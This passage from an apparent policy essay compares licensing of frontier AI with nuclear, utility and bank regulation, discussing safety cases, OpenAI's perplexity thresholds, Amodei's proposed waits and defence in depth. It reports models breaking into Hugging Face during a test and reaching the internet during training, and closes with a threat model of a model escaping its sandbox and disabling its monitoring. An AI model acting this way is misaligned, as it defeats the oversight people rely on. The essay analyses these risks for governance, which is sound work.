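| Forecastable growth | Roughly, with persistent errors | Yes for most single projects | Yes, because the design sets the reactor's output | Partly, since the bank chooses how much to lend | Poorly, especially for particular abilities |
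| Known ways to meet the requirement | Yes | Yes | Yes, for an approved design | Yes, raise capital or hold fewer risky assets | For some risks only |
| Outside authority that can refuse | Often, with powers that vary by state | Yes, the local government | Yes, the NRC | Yes, bank supervisors | In part, mainly in the European Union |
| Rivals under the same rule | Often no local rival | Yes within one area, less so between areas | Yes within the United States | Mostly, but not lenders outside the banking system | No |
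| Danger begins only at use | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly, once the reactor has fuel | Mostly, once the bank makes the loan | No |

AI development doesn't fully meet any of the six conditions, but some conditions matter more than others. Nuclear licensing has no common unit for trading more safety equipment for more reactor power, yet it still stops a company from operating an unfinished plant. Licensing does need criteria that someone can check and an authority that can refuse permission.

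The last row is harder to apply to AI. A reactor without fuel can sit safely for years while its owner and the NRC settle disputes, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and another model reached the internet during training. Approval only before release would come too late to address these dangers. The AI equivalent of the NRC's finding would have to come before large training runs, and again before staff give the model wider access.

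Nuclear regulators can inspect a finished reactor before it becomes dangerous, but an AI evaluator would have to approve the precautions for a training run before the model exists and keep checking while training continues.

If a utility is short of 740 megawatts, engineers know how to build a plant to supply them, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a highly capable model is aligned. A condition that a developer can't yet meet works as a ban of unknown length, which gives the developer a strong reason to change the condition. Florida's experience with roads suggests that a government may also change a requirement when it becomes too expensive.

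### Arguments for and against the comparison

AI governance researchers have mostly borrowed methods from these sectors one at a time, and safety cases are the main example. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats a system as safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk. The NRC similarly asks for "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty. Feakins and colleagues rethink AI safety cases based on how older industries use them.

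In its September guidelines, OpenAI acknowledged that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its wording implies that developers can't match that rigour yet, though the company did not claim that doing so is impossible.

This is a good reason not to treat an AI safety case like a reactor's, but a weaker reason to leave the criteria open until the model is finished. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid, and a list that had to last ten years, as Vogtle's did, would probably be useless for AI. But a list that only had to last for one training run might be useful. The NRC can also approve changes to a licence, so a company that finds a better method can ask to use it, though it can't approve the change itself.

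OpenAI's plan of 30 November to base shared thresholds mainly on perplexity comes closest to seeking a common unit. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models effectively, according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Perplexity would measure growth and monitorability one part of safety, but OpenAI gives no rule for converting one into the other. A bank must hold another $1 of capital for each additional $12.50 of risk-weighted assets, whereas under OpenAI's proposal somebody would still have to judge how much monitoring must improve before the next improvement in perplexity.

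OpenAI admits that applying shared standards will require some judgement. Its concern that careful developers will lose out to careless ones has a precedent in banking, where governments agreed on common capital rules partly because countries with strict rules didn't want their banks to lose business to foreign ones. Bank supervisors enforce those rules, but InfoCom noted that OpenAI had not specified how its limits would be enforced or what governments would do.

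OpenAI also proposes an evolving limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, even if developers align it perfectly. This limit has no close parallel in the four sectors. A utility can serve any amount of demand if it builds enough plants, and a bank can keep growing if it keeps raising capital. OpenAI argues that AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, so there may be no sufficient safeguard for some levels of capability.

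Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators resembles bank supervision. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, he also compared his 60-to-90-day wait to part of a nuclear reactor, writing that it would "function as a control rod" for AI systems that help build their successors.

The wait Amodei proposes is only partly like a control rod. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each generation of the chain reaction produces fewer of the next. The wait would put more time between models without reducing each model's ability to improve its successor. It is more like the small share of neutrons, less than 1% in a typical reactor, that appear seconds or minutes after the others. These delayed neutrons slow changes in the reactor enough for operators and automatic systems to respond. The wait would similarly give safety teams time to respond, but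 someone would still need a way to stop the process, and Amodei's proposals leave that to the regulators who could block a model.

OpenAI uses defence in depth, another idea familiar from nuclear power. It describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes, monitoring and alignment, meant to ensure that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. Three layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only 0.1% of the time if their failures were independent.

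The weak point is the assumption that the layers fail independently. Fukushima lost its main power supply and most of its backup generators because both were vulnerable to the same disaster. A model good enough at hacking might likewise use the same skills to escape its sandbox and disable its monitoring. If one such cause defeats all three layers just 2% of the time, the chance of total failure is at least 20 times as high as it would be if the layers failed independently. Nuclear engineers can move a generator to higher ground so that one flood won't reach everything. AI developers would need to find safeguards that a capable model can't defeat in the same way, and to test them together as well as one at a time.
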